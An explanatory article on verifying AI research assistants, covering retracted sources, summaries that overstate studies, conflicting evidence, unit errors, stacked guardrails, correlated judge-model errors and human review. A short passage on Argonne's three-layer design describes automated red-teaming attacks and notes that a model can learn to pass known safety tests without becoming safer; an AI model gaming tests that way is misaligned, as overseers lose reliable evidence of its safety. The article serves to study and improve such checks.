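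A retracted finding may still be true. Among the notices that Gracia matched, 27% gave errors or unreliable results as a reason and 7% gave falsified or fabricated data, while 11% gave plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication. The result of a duplicated paper may still be sound, in which case a scientist can cite the original. The checker should show the reason for the retraction as well as the warning.

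To measure how well a system avoids relying on retracted work, Chauhan proposes

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim).

An answer with 40 supporting citations, one of them retracted, scores 0.975, even if its main conclusion depends on that one paper. Chauhan acknowledges that a high score alone isn't reassuring and considers the measure most informative on contested or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

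### Retrieval, retraining and editing

Retrieval works with closed models, shows the user where a claim came from, and can reflect a retraction as soon as the register lists it. The model may still leave out part of a revision, as happened in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, so the final answer needs to be checked against the source.

Retraining can update many facts at once, but Cheng and colleagues considered it too expensive for keeping up with constantly changing sources. The new training data will also contain many of the old papers. Two of the models in the Cochrane test, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, had been trained further on biomedical papers and still gave the outdated verdict 37% of the time. They were small, early models, so this is weak evidence about what retraining could achieve now. Gracia recommends labelling corrected and retracted texts so that developers can remove, replace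 or flag them, but didn't test whether such labels in training data improve a model's answers. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so a laboratory would have to repeat its safety tests after each update.

Editing changes a few of the model's weights to replace a single stored fact. In a simplified version, a matrix W in one layer turns an input pattern k, such as the pattern for "the recommended treatment for this disease", into an output Wk. To make the output v instead, the smallest change to the matrix is

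W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, as intended. But the edit also changes the output for any other pattern that overlaps with k, so it can alter answers to other questions. It may also leave the old fact and conclusions that depended on it in place elsewhere in the model. Practical methods try to limit these side effects.

Vladika and colleagues list editing as a possible remedy but didn't test it. Even the antibiotics verdict would be hard to edit into a model, because it has conditions about who benefits, by how much and with what downsides. Editing also requires access to the weights, and a laboratory would have to repeat the edits whenever it switched models. For most laboratories, retrieval combined with a retraction lookup is more practical. Retraining is more useful when a field has developed new terms or methods that the model needs to understand the papers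 it retrieves.

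## Conflicting findings, local context and data from several disciplines

An answer can cite a sound, current study and still mislead by applying its result too widely. For example, it might use a trial of one dose in teenagers to advise everyone with the disease, or assume that a yield gain measured on acid soil would occur on any soil. Pantha and colleagues count this as a failure of "knowledge contextualization", along with poor handling of conflicting studies and answers that draw on only one discipline when the question involves several.

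### Summaries that claim more than the study

The best-known test of this problem is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*). It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Conclusions counted as broad if they described a whole category without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense or recommended an action.

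The odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), while the experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. The comparison with experts covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

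Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made the problem worse. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

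The measure is strict enough to count changes that many readers would consider harmless. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and a summary that changed this to "does not significantly increase" counted as broader. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original wording and didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, so their figures measure how often summaries lose the original's caution rather than how often they are false.

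Newer models have since replaced all ten, but the problem remains. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports from them. A language model compared each report's main conclusions with the documents the report cited and scored them from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence. On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are approximate, because a human annotator gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the model had scored that high.

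One reason may be that the systems rarely open the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on the extracts that the search tool returned. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or with the documents and the instructions together.

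| What the model received | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, unlike in the earlier study, perhaps because they specified what the model should do with the evidence instead of just requiring accuracy. They worked best when the model also had the passages that contained the limitations.

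Full text also matters because a summary can match the abstract and still overstate the study. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of each paper. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the main claim tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use.

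### A scope check

A lenient entailment check may pass a sentence that is on the right subject but too broad. A scope check extracts four things from both the source and the answer: the population, the setting (including dose, duration and comparison group), what the researchers measured, and the strength of the claim. It flags any part of the answer that is broader or stronger than the source.

In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, Llama 3.3 summarised a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people. It described the drug as an effective and safe option for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes.

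| Part of the claim | Conclusion in the abstract | Summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Young people with type 2 diabetes | Close enough |
| Setting | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week for 26 weeks, compared with placebo | None given | Too broad |
| Measure | Better blood sugar control, no effect on body mass index | Blood sugar control and safety | Safety needs a source |
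| Strength | Better than placebo in this trial | Effective in general | Too strong |

The checker should look for safety results elsewhere in the paper before rejecting that part of the claim. If it finds none, a better summary would be: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index." The doses could go in the same sentence or in a note.

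Software can use fixed patterns to find some of these faults. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated system for reviewing medical studies, lists twelve such patterns. They include causal verbs applied to observational data, conclusions about outcomes that nobody measured, and claims of superiority over treatments that the studies didn't include. Matching patterns takes little computation, but it can't detect that "linear classifiers" is too broad a term when the researchers tested only one.

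*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that writes papers from a researcher's data. Two people audited five finished papers, two by this system and three by a single agent. They found one error in 618 numbers but agreed that five sentences claimed more than the study had tested. The system's auditor had passed some of these sentences because each was linked to a narrower claim that the data supported. Nguyen and Bagci therefore had the auditor first list what the study had not tested, then examine every sentence that used a term from that list.

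With this list, the auditor caught four of the five sentences, up from three, and wrongly flagged 21 of 173 acceptable ones, down from 24. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 16%. The researchers wrote the new rules after seeing the errors, so the result shows only that the approach is promising. An author has to make one small edit for each false alarm.

The same four-part comparison can test whether a finding applies to the person asking. If the agronomist's field has alkaline soil and the biochar trials took place on acid soil, the system should flag the difference, because biochar often makes soil less acid and part of the benefit may come from that. To do this, the system needs information about her soil, either already supplied or requested from her. Every trial will differ from her farm in some way, so the system also has to flag only the differences that are likely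 to affect the result. Soil acidity, for example, matters more than the country in which the trial took place.

### Why sources disagree

When sources give different answers, a system must first determine whether they address the same question. The citation-checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) tells the model to keep all conditions, dates and denominators, and states that "different operating conditions do not establish contradiction". For example, biochar can raise yields in a semi-arid region but have no effect in the humid tropics. Two studies can also differ because one measured grain and the other the whole plant, or because one lasted a single season.

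Results that look contradictory may also be compatible once their error bars are taken into account. Suppose one trial finds a yield gain of 9% (95% interval 2% to 16%) and a similar one finds 2% (−4% to 8%). A program that sorts papers by statistical significance would record one success and one failure. But the uncertainty in the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(3.6² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.7 percentage points,

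where SE is each trial's standard error. The difference of 7 points is therefore uncertain by about 9 points in either direction, and the two trials may well have measured the same effect.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, tested whether models respond properly to different kinds of disagreement. They collected search results for 458 questions, and trained annotators sorted them into five types.

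| Relation between the sources | Example question | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, since it depends on the city |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the different positions neutrally |
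| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | Use the newest figure |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source |

Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to only 36.2% of the questions with conflicting opinions or research results. It usually gave one position or strongly favoured one. The figure rose to 73.3% when the model had to name the type of conflict before answering, and to 87.9% when the researchers supplied the correct type. But naming the type is also hard, and the best model in the 2025 test got 65.3% right. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reran the test on most of the same questions in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70.0% right, compared with 61.3% for the older model.

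Khatri and colleagues also tested small classifiers and found that publication dates made no measurable difference to the classifiers' decisions. This is worrying for a system that must distinguish an outdated result from an ongoing dispute. *ConflictScore* (2026), which proposes a measure of how well answers acknowledge conflicting evidence, found that prompting models to be balanced helped only a little.

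These were mostly everyday web searches, and a neutral summary isn't always right for science. In the diabetes question, for example, some sources describe small studies of adults, while another advises against fasting for several groups, including children. A good answer would separate the groups and weigh the studies. Pantha and colleagues warn against presenting conflicting results as equally valid, which a strictly neutral answer could do.

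### Weighing studies instead of counting them

Counting papers gives a small, imprecise study the same vote as a large one. Systematic reviewers usually combine comparable results by giving each a weight equal to the inverse of its variance:

weight = 1 / SE²,

combined effect = Σ(weight × effect) / Σ weight.

Take three invented biochar trials on maize.

| Trial | Yield gain | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
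|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial A | 20% | 8 points | 0.016 | 5.6% |
| Small trial B | 16% | 8 points | 0.016 | 5.6% |
| Large trial | 1% | 2 points | 0.250 | 88.9% |

Both small trials found statistically significant gains and the large one didn't, so counting papers favours biochar by two to one. The plain average of the three gains is 12%, but the weighted average is 2.9%, with a 95% interval from −0.8% to 6.6%, which is compatible with no benefit.

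This calculation assumes that all three trials measured the same underlying effect. Reviewers test the assumption with

Q = Σ weight × (effect − combined effect)²,

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q,

where k is the number of studies. I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences and not chance. Here Q is 8.15 and I² is 75%, so the assumption looks doubtful. A "random-effects" calculation allows the true effect to vary by adding an estimate of that variation, called τ², to each trial's variance. The weights then become much more equal, and the combined gain rises to 10.6%, with an interval from −3% to 24%.

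The choice of method moves the estimate from 3% to 11%, and three trials are too few to estimate τ² well. A system that reported only one of these figures would hide this uncertainty. It should also look for the reason the trials differ. If the small trials took place on acid soil and the large one on neutral soil, the agronomist needs the result for her own soil. If journals published the small trials only because their results were striking, the large trial is the better guide. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent that combines studies automatically and reports I² and τ² alongside the result, which at least alerts the user to the problem.

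Inverse-variance weights also reflect only random error. A trial of 10,000 plots gets a very large weight even if farmers put the biochar on their best land. Reviewers therefore assess each study's risk of bias separately, checking, for example, how researchers assigned treatments and how much data is missing. Many then rate the whole body of evidence with GRADE, a standard scheme in which evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and is marked down for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision or a poor match with the question. A system could follow the same procedure, then repeat the calculation without the weakest studies to see whether the conclusion changes.

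How well models can assess risk of bias is unclear. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an estimate that people need 30 to 60 minutes per study, and an earlier test in which people and models agreed on the overall risk of bias only 61% of the time. In a more recent test, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from papers on microbes and cancer. The models still needed improvement at criticising methods and identifying contradictions, the skills that matter most when studies conflict.

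### Models against systematic reviews

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers. They wrote 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that there wasn't enough data.

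DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. The models did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, because they tended to commit to a definite answer. Medical fine-tuning didn't improve any of the models and usually made them worse. Asking the models to consider each study's design, population and grade of evidence didn't help either.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models accept what studies report and lack the reviewers' scepticism. That is plausible, but DeepSeek V3 also classified which studies agreed with the review. If it misread a paper, it would probably record a disagreement and then get the question wrong for the same reason, which would widen the gap between the two figures.

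The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies, and the reviewers may have had more information. All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. A laboratory could still use the same design to test its own assistant. It could take a few recent reviews in its field and check whether the assistant reaches the same conclusions from the same papers, paying most attention to the reviews in which the studies disagreed.

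Singha Roy and colleagues offer a practical way to make an assistant more sceptical. For each claim, one agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for limits and counter-evidence. The system then groups the findings by topic, so that all the results on cost, for example, are grouped together. They collected this evidence to score the reports, but it also improved them. When Sonnet 5 revised its reports with the evidence, its score on an independent marking scheme rose by 12.0 points, compared with 9.7 when it received the full documents, which were about five times as long. Searching for both support and counter-evidence also reduces the risk of citing one trial and ignoring a larger meta-analysis that contradicts it, an error that *DeepFact* (2026) lists among the faults in research reports.

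### Terms, units and coordinates

Combining studies from different disciplines is harder because the same word can mean different things. A meteorologist may use "drought" to mean a period of unusually low rainfall, while an agronomist may mean that the soil is too dry for the crop. An irrigated field can go through a meteorological drought without an agricultural one. A language model that pools "drought" studies from both disciplines may therefore average largely unrelated results, and a check that compares wording would not catch the mistake.

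Units can hide similar differences. American researchers often report yields in bushels per acre, and a bushel is 56 pounds for maize but 60 for wheat. A yield of 100 bushels per acre is 6.3 tonnes per hectare for maize and 6.7 for wheat. A conversion that uses the wrong crop's bushel weight can be off by 7%, which is close to the size of the effect in many field trials.

Coordinates are easy to misread too. Some mapping programs put latitude first and others longitude. A field at 15° north and 30° east is in Sudan, but swapping the numbers puts it in Libya. Both places are on land in dry regions, so a test for impossible values would miss the error, and the model could attach the wrong rainfall record to the trial. Positions in a genome are also easy to misread, because some file formats number the first base of a chromosome 0 and others number it 1, and the same gene can have a different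 position in each version of the reference genome.

The obvious remedy is to attach the missing information to every value, so that a yield carries its unit and crop, a location its coordinate system, and a gene its reference version. A field-specific validator (a small program that applies the rules for one kind of data) can then convert the values, or reject them if something is missing. Shared vocabularies standardize terms in a similar way. PubMed, for example, indexes medical papers with a controlled list of terms called MeSH, so a search can find papers that use different names for the same condition. A vocabulary helps only if papers are given the right terms, and a model that misunderstands "drought" in a paper can assign the wrong one.

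### Data that a text guard cannot read

A guard model that reads only text can examine a figure's caption but not the figure. It can accept a molecule or protein sequence as a string of letters, but it may get very little information from them, as Quan and colleagues found with dangerous proteins.

Even tables can be hard for a program to read. Nguyen and Bagci built a program to check the numbers in finished papers against the original results, and its first version read only 54% of the table cells. It also flagged 157 of 528 correct numbers, mostly because its answer key had no entry for them. After they improved how it read tables and sent numbers without an entry to a person, the program read 78% of the cells and flagged 47 correct numbers. A report from such a program should include how much of the paper it read, since finding no errors in half a table doesn't show that the rest is correct.

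Nguyen and Bagci's system checks figures in two ways. Ordinary code measures text size, contrast and overlapping labels, and then a model that can read images judges whether the figure conveys its message. In one run, the image model rejected a chart whose vertical axis started at 50, which exaggerated a drop. A text guard would have missed this because every number on the chart was correct. Nguyen and Bagci counted the problems their system caught but didn't measure how many misleading figures it let through.

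Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, reports the computational biologist Thomas Burger's argument that the risk is greater when a model changes the data itself. Burger is concerned with "omics" experiments, which measure thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once. Researchers lose time and money if a model suggests a drug that later fails in the laboratory, but when a model fills in missing measurements or cleans up a signal, any mistake it makes becomes part of the evidence. Burger warns that researchers would have trouble noticing such a change because it happens partway through a long chain of processing.

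Some specialist models indicate when their output may be unreliable. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reported that it can invent structure in regions that have no fixed shape, but that low confidence scores can reveal this. Researchers can also guard against errors by keeping the raw data, labelling every value that a model supplied and repeating the analysis without those values. If an effect then disappears, it needs a new experiment before anyone reports it.

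No single guard can process all of this, so a system needs to route each item to a suitable tool. Chemistry software can check molecules, sequence-comparison programs can check proteins, and mapping libraries can check locations. Pantha and colleagues likewise suggest giving models tools from the relevant disciplines. The router should mark any item it can't identify as "not checked" instead of letting it pass.

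Routing can also control costs. Khatri and colleagues used cheap classifiers for most questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the quarter where the classifiers' confidence was lowest. For eight of the 11 classifiers, this combination was statistically tied with using Gemini for every question, at 25% to 37% of the cost. The test involved sorting conflicts between web pages, so a laboratory would have to check whether routing also works for scientific data.

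### When each part is right and the conclusion is wrong

In an invented example, the agronomist's assistant draws on studies from three fields and concludes that biochar helps soil hold water, raises maize yields by 9% and pays for itself within five years. Each claim has a source and passes both an entailment check and a scope check, but the studies used different amounts of biochar.

| Field | Finding | Amount in the paper | Tonnes per hectare |
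|---|---|---|---|
| Soil science | Potted soil held more water | 2% of the soil's mass | 39 |
| Agronomy | Maize yields rose by 9% | 10 tonnes per hectare | 10 |
| Economics | Biochar paid for itself in five years | 5 tonnes per hectare | 5 |

The conversion in the top row assumes that the farmer mixes biochar into the top 15 centimetres of soil, and that a cubic metre of soil weighs 1.3 tonnes. That layer then weighs 10,000 × 0.15 × 1.3 = 1,950 tonnes per hectare, and 2% of this is 39 tonnes. Nobody has shown that a single amount of biochar has all three effects. At 39 tonnes per hectare, the farmer would pay for nearly eight times as much biochar as the economists assumed, and at 5 tonnes the soil might hold hardly any more water.

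A program could detect this mismatch by listing the quantities that the parts share, such as the dose, region and period, converting them to the same units and comparing them. The mismatch isn't visible until the units are converted, because "2%" and "5 tonnes per hectare" don't look like measures of the same quantity. The conversion requires information about soil depth and density, which an economist may not know and a validator for economic data may not include.

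Other faulty combinations contain no quantities to compare. Singha Roy and colleagues call the general problem "unsupported composition" and give the example of a report claiming that three computing techniques together would keep very large models fast. The sources showed that each technique can reduce computation in particular settings, but no source had tested all three together, and each technique adds some overhead. A checker that examined the three parts separately would find support for all of them. To catch the error, it has to check the combined conclusion as a separate claim and look for a source that tested the combination. If it finds none, the answer should present the conclusion as a hypothesis.

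## Combining checks and deciding what people must review

One answer about biochar can need a reference lookup, an entailment check, a unit conversion and the judgement of someone who knows the soil. Running every check on every answer would take too much time and money, so a laboratory has to decide which checks to combine and which results a person should examine.

### What each kind of access costs

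Pantha and colleagues use "white-box" for methods that change the model, such as further training and weight edits, or read its internal activity, such as probes. These methods can sometimes detect an error that the model repeats every time. But the laboratory needs the model's weights, the hardware to run it, and time to repeat its safety tests after every change. Anindya Das Antar, who studies guardrails at the University of Notre Dame, calls retraining "costly and resource-intensive" in AIhub's *Interview with Anindya Das Antar* (2026).

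Black-box methods, such as guard models, reference lookups and entailment checks, don't need access to a model's internals, so a laboratory can keep them when it switches models. The fees can be very low. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents per paper for a review by GPT-5.5 and about $50 for one by the commercial tool Refine.ink. The time people spend on false alarms is usually a bigger burden than the fees.

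Grey-box methods combine white-box and black-box techniques. For example, a laboratory could train its own model to cite a source passage for each claim, then use separate software to compare the claim with that passage. The training should make errors rarer and the software should catch some of the rest, but the laboratory has to pay for both. Laboratories that use closed models are mostly limited to black-box methods.

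### Argonne's three layers

In March 2026, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory proposed a design that uses both kinds of access. Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, describe three layers:

- A red-teaming layer, in which AI agents write attacks specific to a scientific field, try them on stand-in models and collect the ones that work.
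- An internal layer, in which developers use those attacks to train a safer model for the system's main reasoning.
- An external layer, which rates the risk of each incoming request, then checks the answer for unsupported claims, unsafe advice and confidential data.

The design is conceptual. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the mechanisms are already well established, and they report no miss rates, false alarm rates or running costs.

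The plan would use the collected attacks both to train the internal model and to evaluate it. But a model can learn to pass a known test without becoming safer, a problem that Chaturvedi and colleagues criticise in existing benchmarks. The developers would need to keep some attacks out of training, preferably ones written by people or unrelated models.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Two checks that each miss 20% of bad answers will together miss 20% × 20% = 4% if their errors are independent. If they miss the same answers, the second check adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. In general,

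joint miss rate = m² + φ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each check and φ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

A second check can also add false alarms. If each check independently flags 5% of good answers, and the system stops anything that either one flags, it will stop 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of good answers. The table shows the effect on 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad.

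| Arrangement | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| Two independent checks, either can flag | 48 | 93 | 34% |
| Two checks with the same misses but independent false alarms, either can flag | 40 | 93 | 30% |
| Two independent checks, both must flag | 32 | 2 | 93% |

The third arrangement is worse than a single check because it nearly doubles the false alarms and catches nothing more. Requiring both checks to flag a problem makes sense before accusing an author of inventing references, because a false alarm there does serious harm. Letting either check stop an answer is better when the answer describes a laboratory procedure that could injure someone.

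In their 2023 tests of NeMo Guardrails, Rebedea and colleagues measured the effect of adding a second check. With one OpenAI model, checking only the user's request blocked 87% of harmful requests and 3% of helpful ones. Checking the reply as well raised these figures to 97% and 5%, so the second check stopped about three quarters of the harmful requests that had passed the first. Applying the two checks to different texts may have helped.

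### Why similar models share errors

Checks that use language models to judge the same text are much less independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers do entailment checks on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2,

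where k is the number of models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If two checks that each miss 20% had the same correlation, they would together miss about 10%, not 4%.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so some of the "errors" are debatable. The sentences weren't scientific, and newer models have replaced most of the nine models tested. Still, other tests have produced similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least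 one model was right.

A likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same text, including the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily be better at checking one another.

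A laboratory can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If several models all label both a claim and its negation as true, they are all wrong about the same one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such contradictions to calculate the minimum amount of shared error. This method misses errors where the models consistently give the same wrong answer, because those answers don't contradict each other.

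### Searching for errors instead of voting

Several models are more useful when each one looks for faults and a person reads all the findings. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through language models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the pre-registration (a plan filed before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Checking papers against a list of required statements would probably be a better safeguard here than adding another model.

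Someone also has to read the findings. The 11 runs that Litvak lists produced 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper including duplicates, and nobody measured how many were correct.

The second reviewer may not need to be a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and technical writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

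Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence. A registry lookup, a rerun of the code and a proof checker can all fail, but not because a model learned a false fact in training. For the biochar answer, a reference lookup and a program that compares doses would probably add more than a second and third model reading the same paragraph.

### When guardrails conflict

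Combined guardrails can also conflict with each other. Dong and colleagues discuss the tension between safety and usefulness, since guardrails can make a model's answers more conservative in general. Pantha and colleagues note that privacy can conflict with fairness. For example, a privacy filter that removes patients' sex and ethnicity also removes the information a fairness check needs to compare groups.

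Privacy can also obstruct verification. Outsiders can't rerun an analysis if they aren't allowed to see the patient records behind it. A detailed log of an agent's actions helps people check its work, but it may contain confidential text.

Changing where or when a check runs can resolve some of these conflicts. Suppose the agronomist must keep the location of a farmer's field confidential, but the scope check requires the field's soil type and rainfall. A program on her computer can look up both, delete the coordinates and send the model only "alkaline soil, 400 millimetres of rain a year". For patient records, an independent researcher could rerun the analysis inside the hospital's secure enclave and report whether the results match. If that isn't possible, the paper should state that nobody outside the hospital has checked the analysis.

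### Testing a guardrail against experts' answers

Because guardrails interact, a laboratory also needs to know which ones help. Comparing the system with and without its guardrails shows only their combined effect, and testing every combination of ten guardrails would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) proposes a statistical method for evaluating guardrails that engineers write as instructions in the prompt.

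Experts first provide a set of cases with the outputs they would want. The method then estimates an activation probability θ for each guardrail, which reflects how much that guardrail helps to reproduce the experts' outputs. It does this with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | experts' outputs) ∝ p(experts' outputs | θ) × p(θ).

The result is a range of plausible values for each θ. A narrow range near zero suggests that the guardrail is useless, while a wide range means that the laboratory needs more cases.

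Das Antar and colleagues tested the method on judging the quality of CVs and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They included distractor guardrails that the method should reject. According to AIhub, the method identified the useful guardrails, and the model came closer to the experts' expectations with these guardrails than without any.

Neither task resembles a research question, but a laboratory could build a similar test. Agronomists could write model answers to 200 questions about soil treatments, then check whether instructions such as "give the soil type of each trial" bring the assistant's answers closer to theirs. This method measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy, so if the agronomists all favour biochar, it will select guardrails that make the assistant favour biochar too.

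### What scientists want to keep in their own hands

Statistics can't determine which decisions should stay with people. The research institute Ai2 asked 17 US scientists about this. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which Ai2 published in November 2026, groups their conditions for trusting an agent under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Many of the scientists would gladly hand over processing large datasets, coding, documentation and administration. Several checked AI answers against the original papers, and some worried that a tool would retrieve only studies that supported a favoured idea.

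The scientists in Ai2's study disagreed about where to limit their use of AI. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*, one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had concerns about using it to review other people's unpublished work. A political scientist feared that limits on what AI systems may discuss would obstruct research into political violence. Ai2 reports that one early-career biologist limited AI use because doing a task by hand is also how people learn it, and other trainees might reasonably set limits for the same reason.

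The interviews were exploratory and came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so they don't show how common these views are. The views do fit with *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026), which argues that scientists must oversee their agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer for the results. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposes keeping a short record, made during the work, of the choices that AI shaped, so that others can check them. In the biochar project, such a record might note that the assistant suggested excluding two trials and that the agronomist agreed after reading them.

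It is less clear how much checking scientists do in practice. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed 1,819 scientists' ChatGPT messages and found that the scientists followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. The messages don't record checks made outside the chat, such as opening a cited paper, so the true rate of checking could be higher.

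### How well people catch errors

Human reviewers also miss errors, and how many they miss depends on what they see. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation research. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, the three most relevant passages or another model's explanation of the answer.

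The three groups had similar overall accuracy but accepted different shares of the answers: 71.5% with the full article, 64.7% with passages and 86.5% with explanations. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures imply the approximate error rates in the last two columns.

| Material available | Time per answer | Judgments correct | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
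| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

People with explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers, although they were as confident as the other participants. The test put explanations at a disadvantage, because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, even wrong ones. The participants were also members of the public with little stake in the result. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over those with passages could be due to chance.

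Even experts can miss many of an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A review form should therefore require a decision, such as correcting or removing the claim, as well as an agreement score.

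### Matching review to the cost of an error

These results suggest a rough rule for when a person should check an answer. Review is worth the time if

p × d × C > t,

where p is the chance that the answer is still wrong after the automatic checks, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, C is the time an uncaught error would waste and t is the time the review takes.

Checking an answer against passages takes 33 seconds and catches 81% of errors. If 5% of answers are still wrong, this check saves time on average when an error would waste more than about 14 minutes. For a model's explanation, the threshold is about 21 minutes, because the explanation is quicker to read but helps people catch only half as many errors. The rule doesn't count the harm from rejecting good answers. No one should convert an injury or a false accusation into minutes, so a person should review every case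 where an error could cause one.
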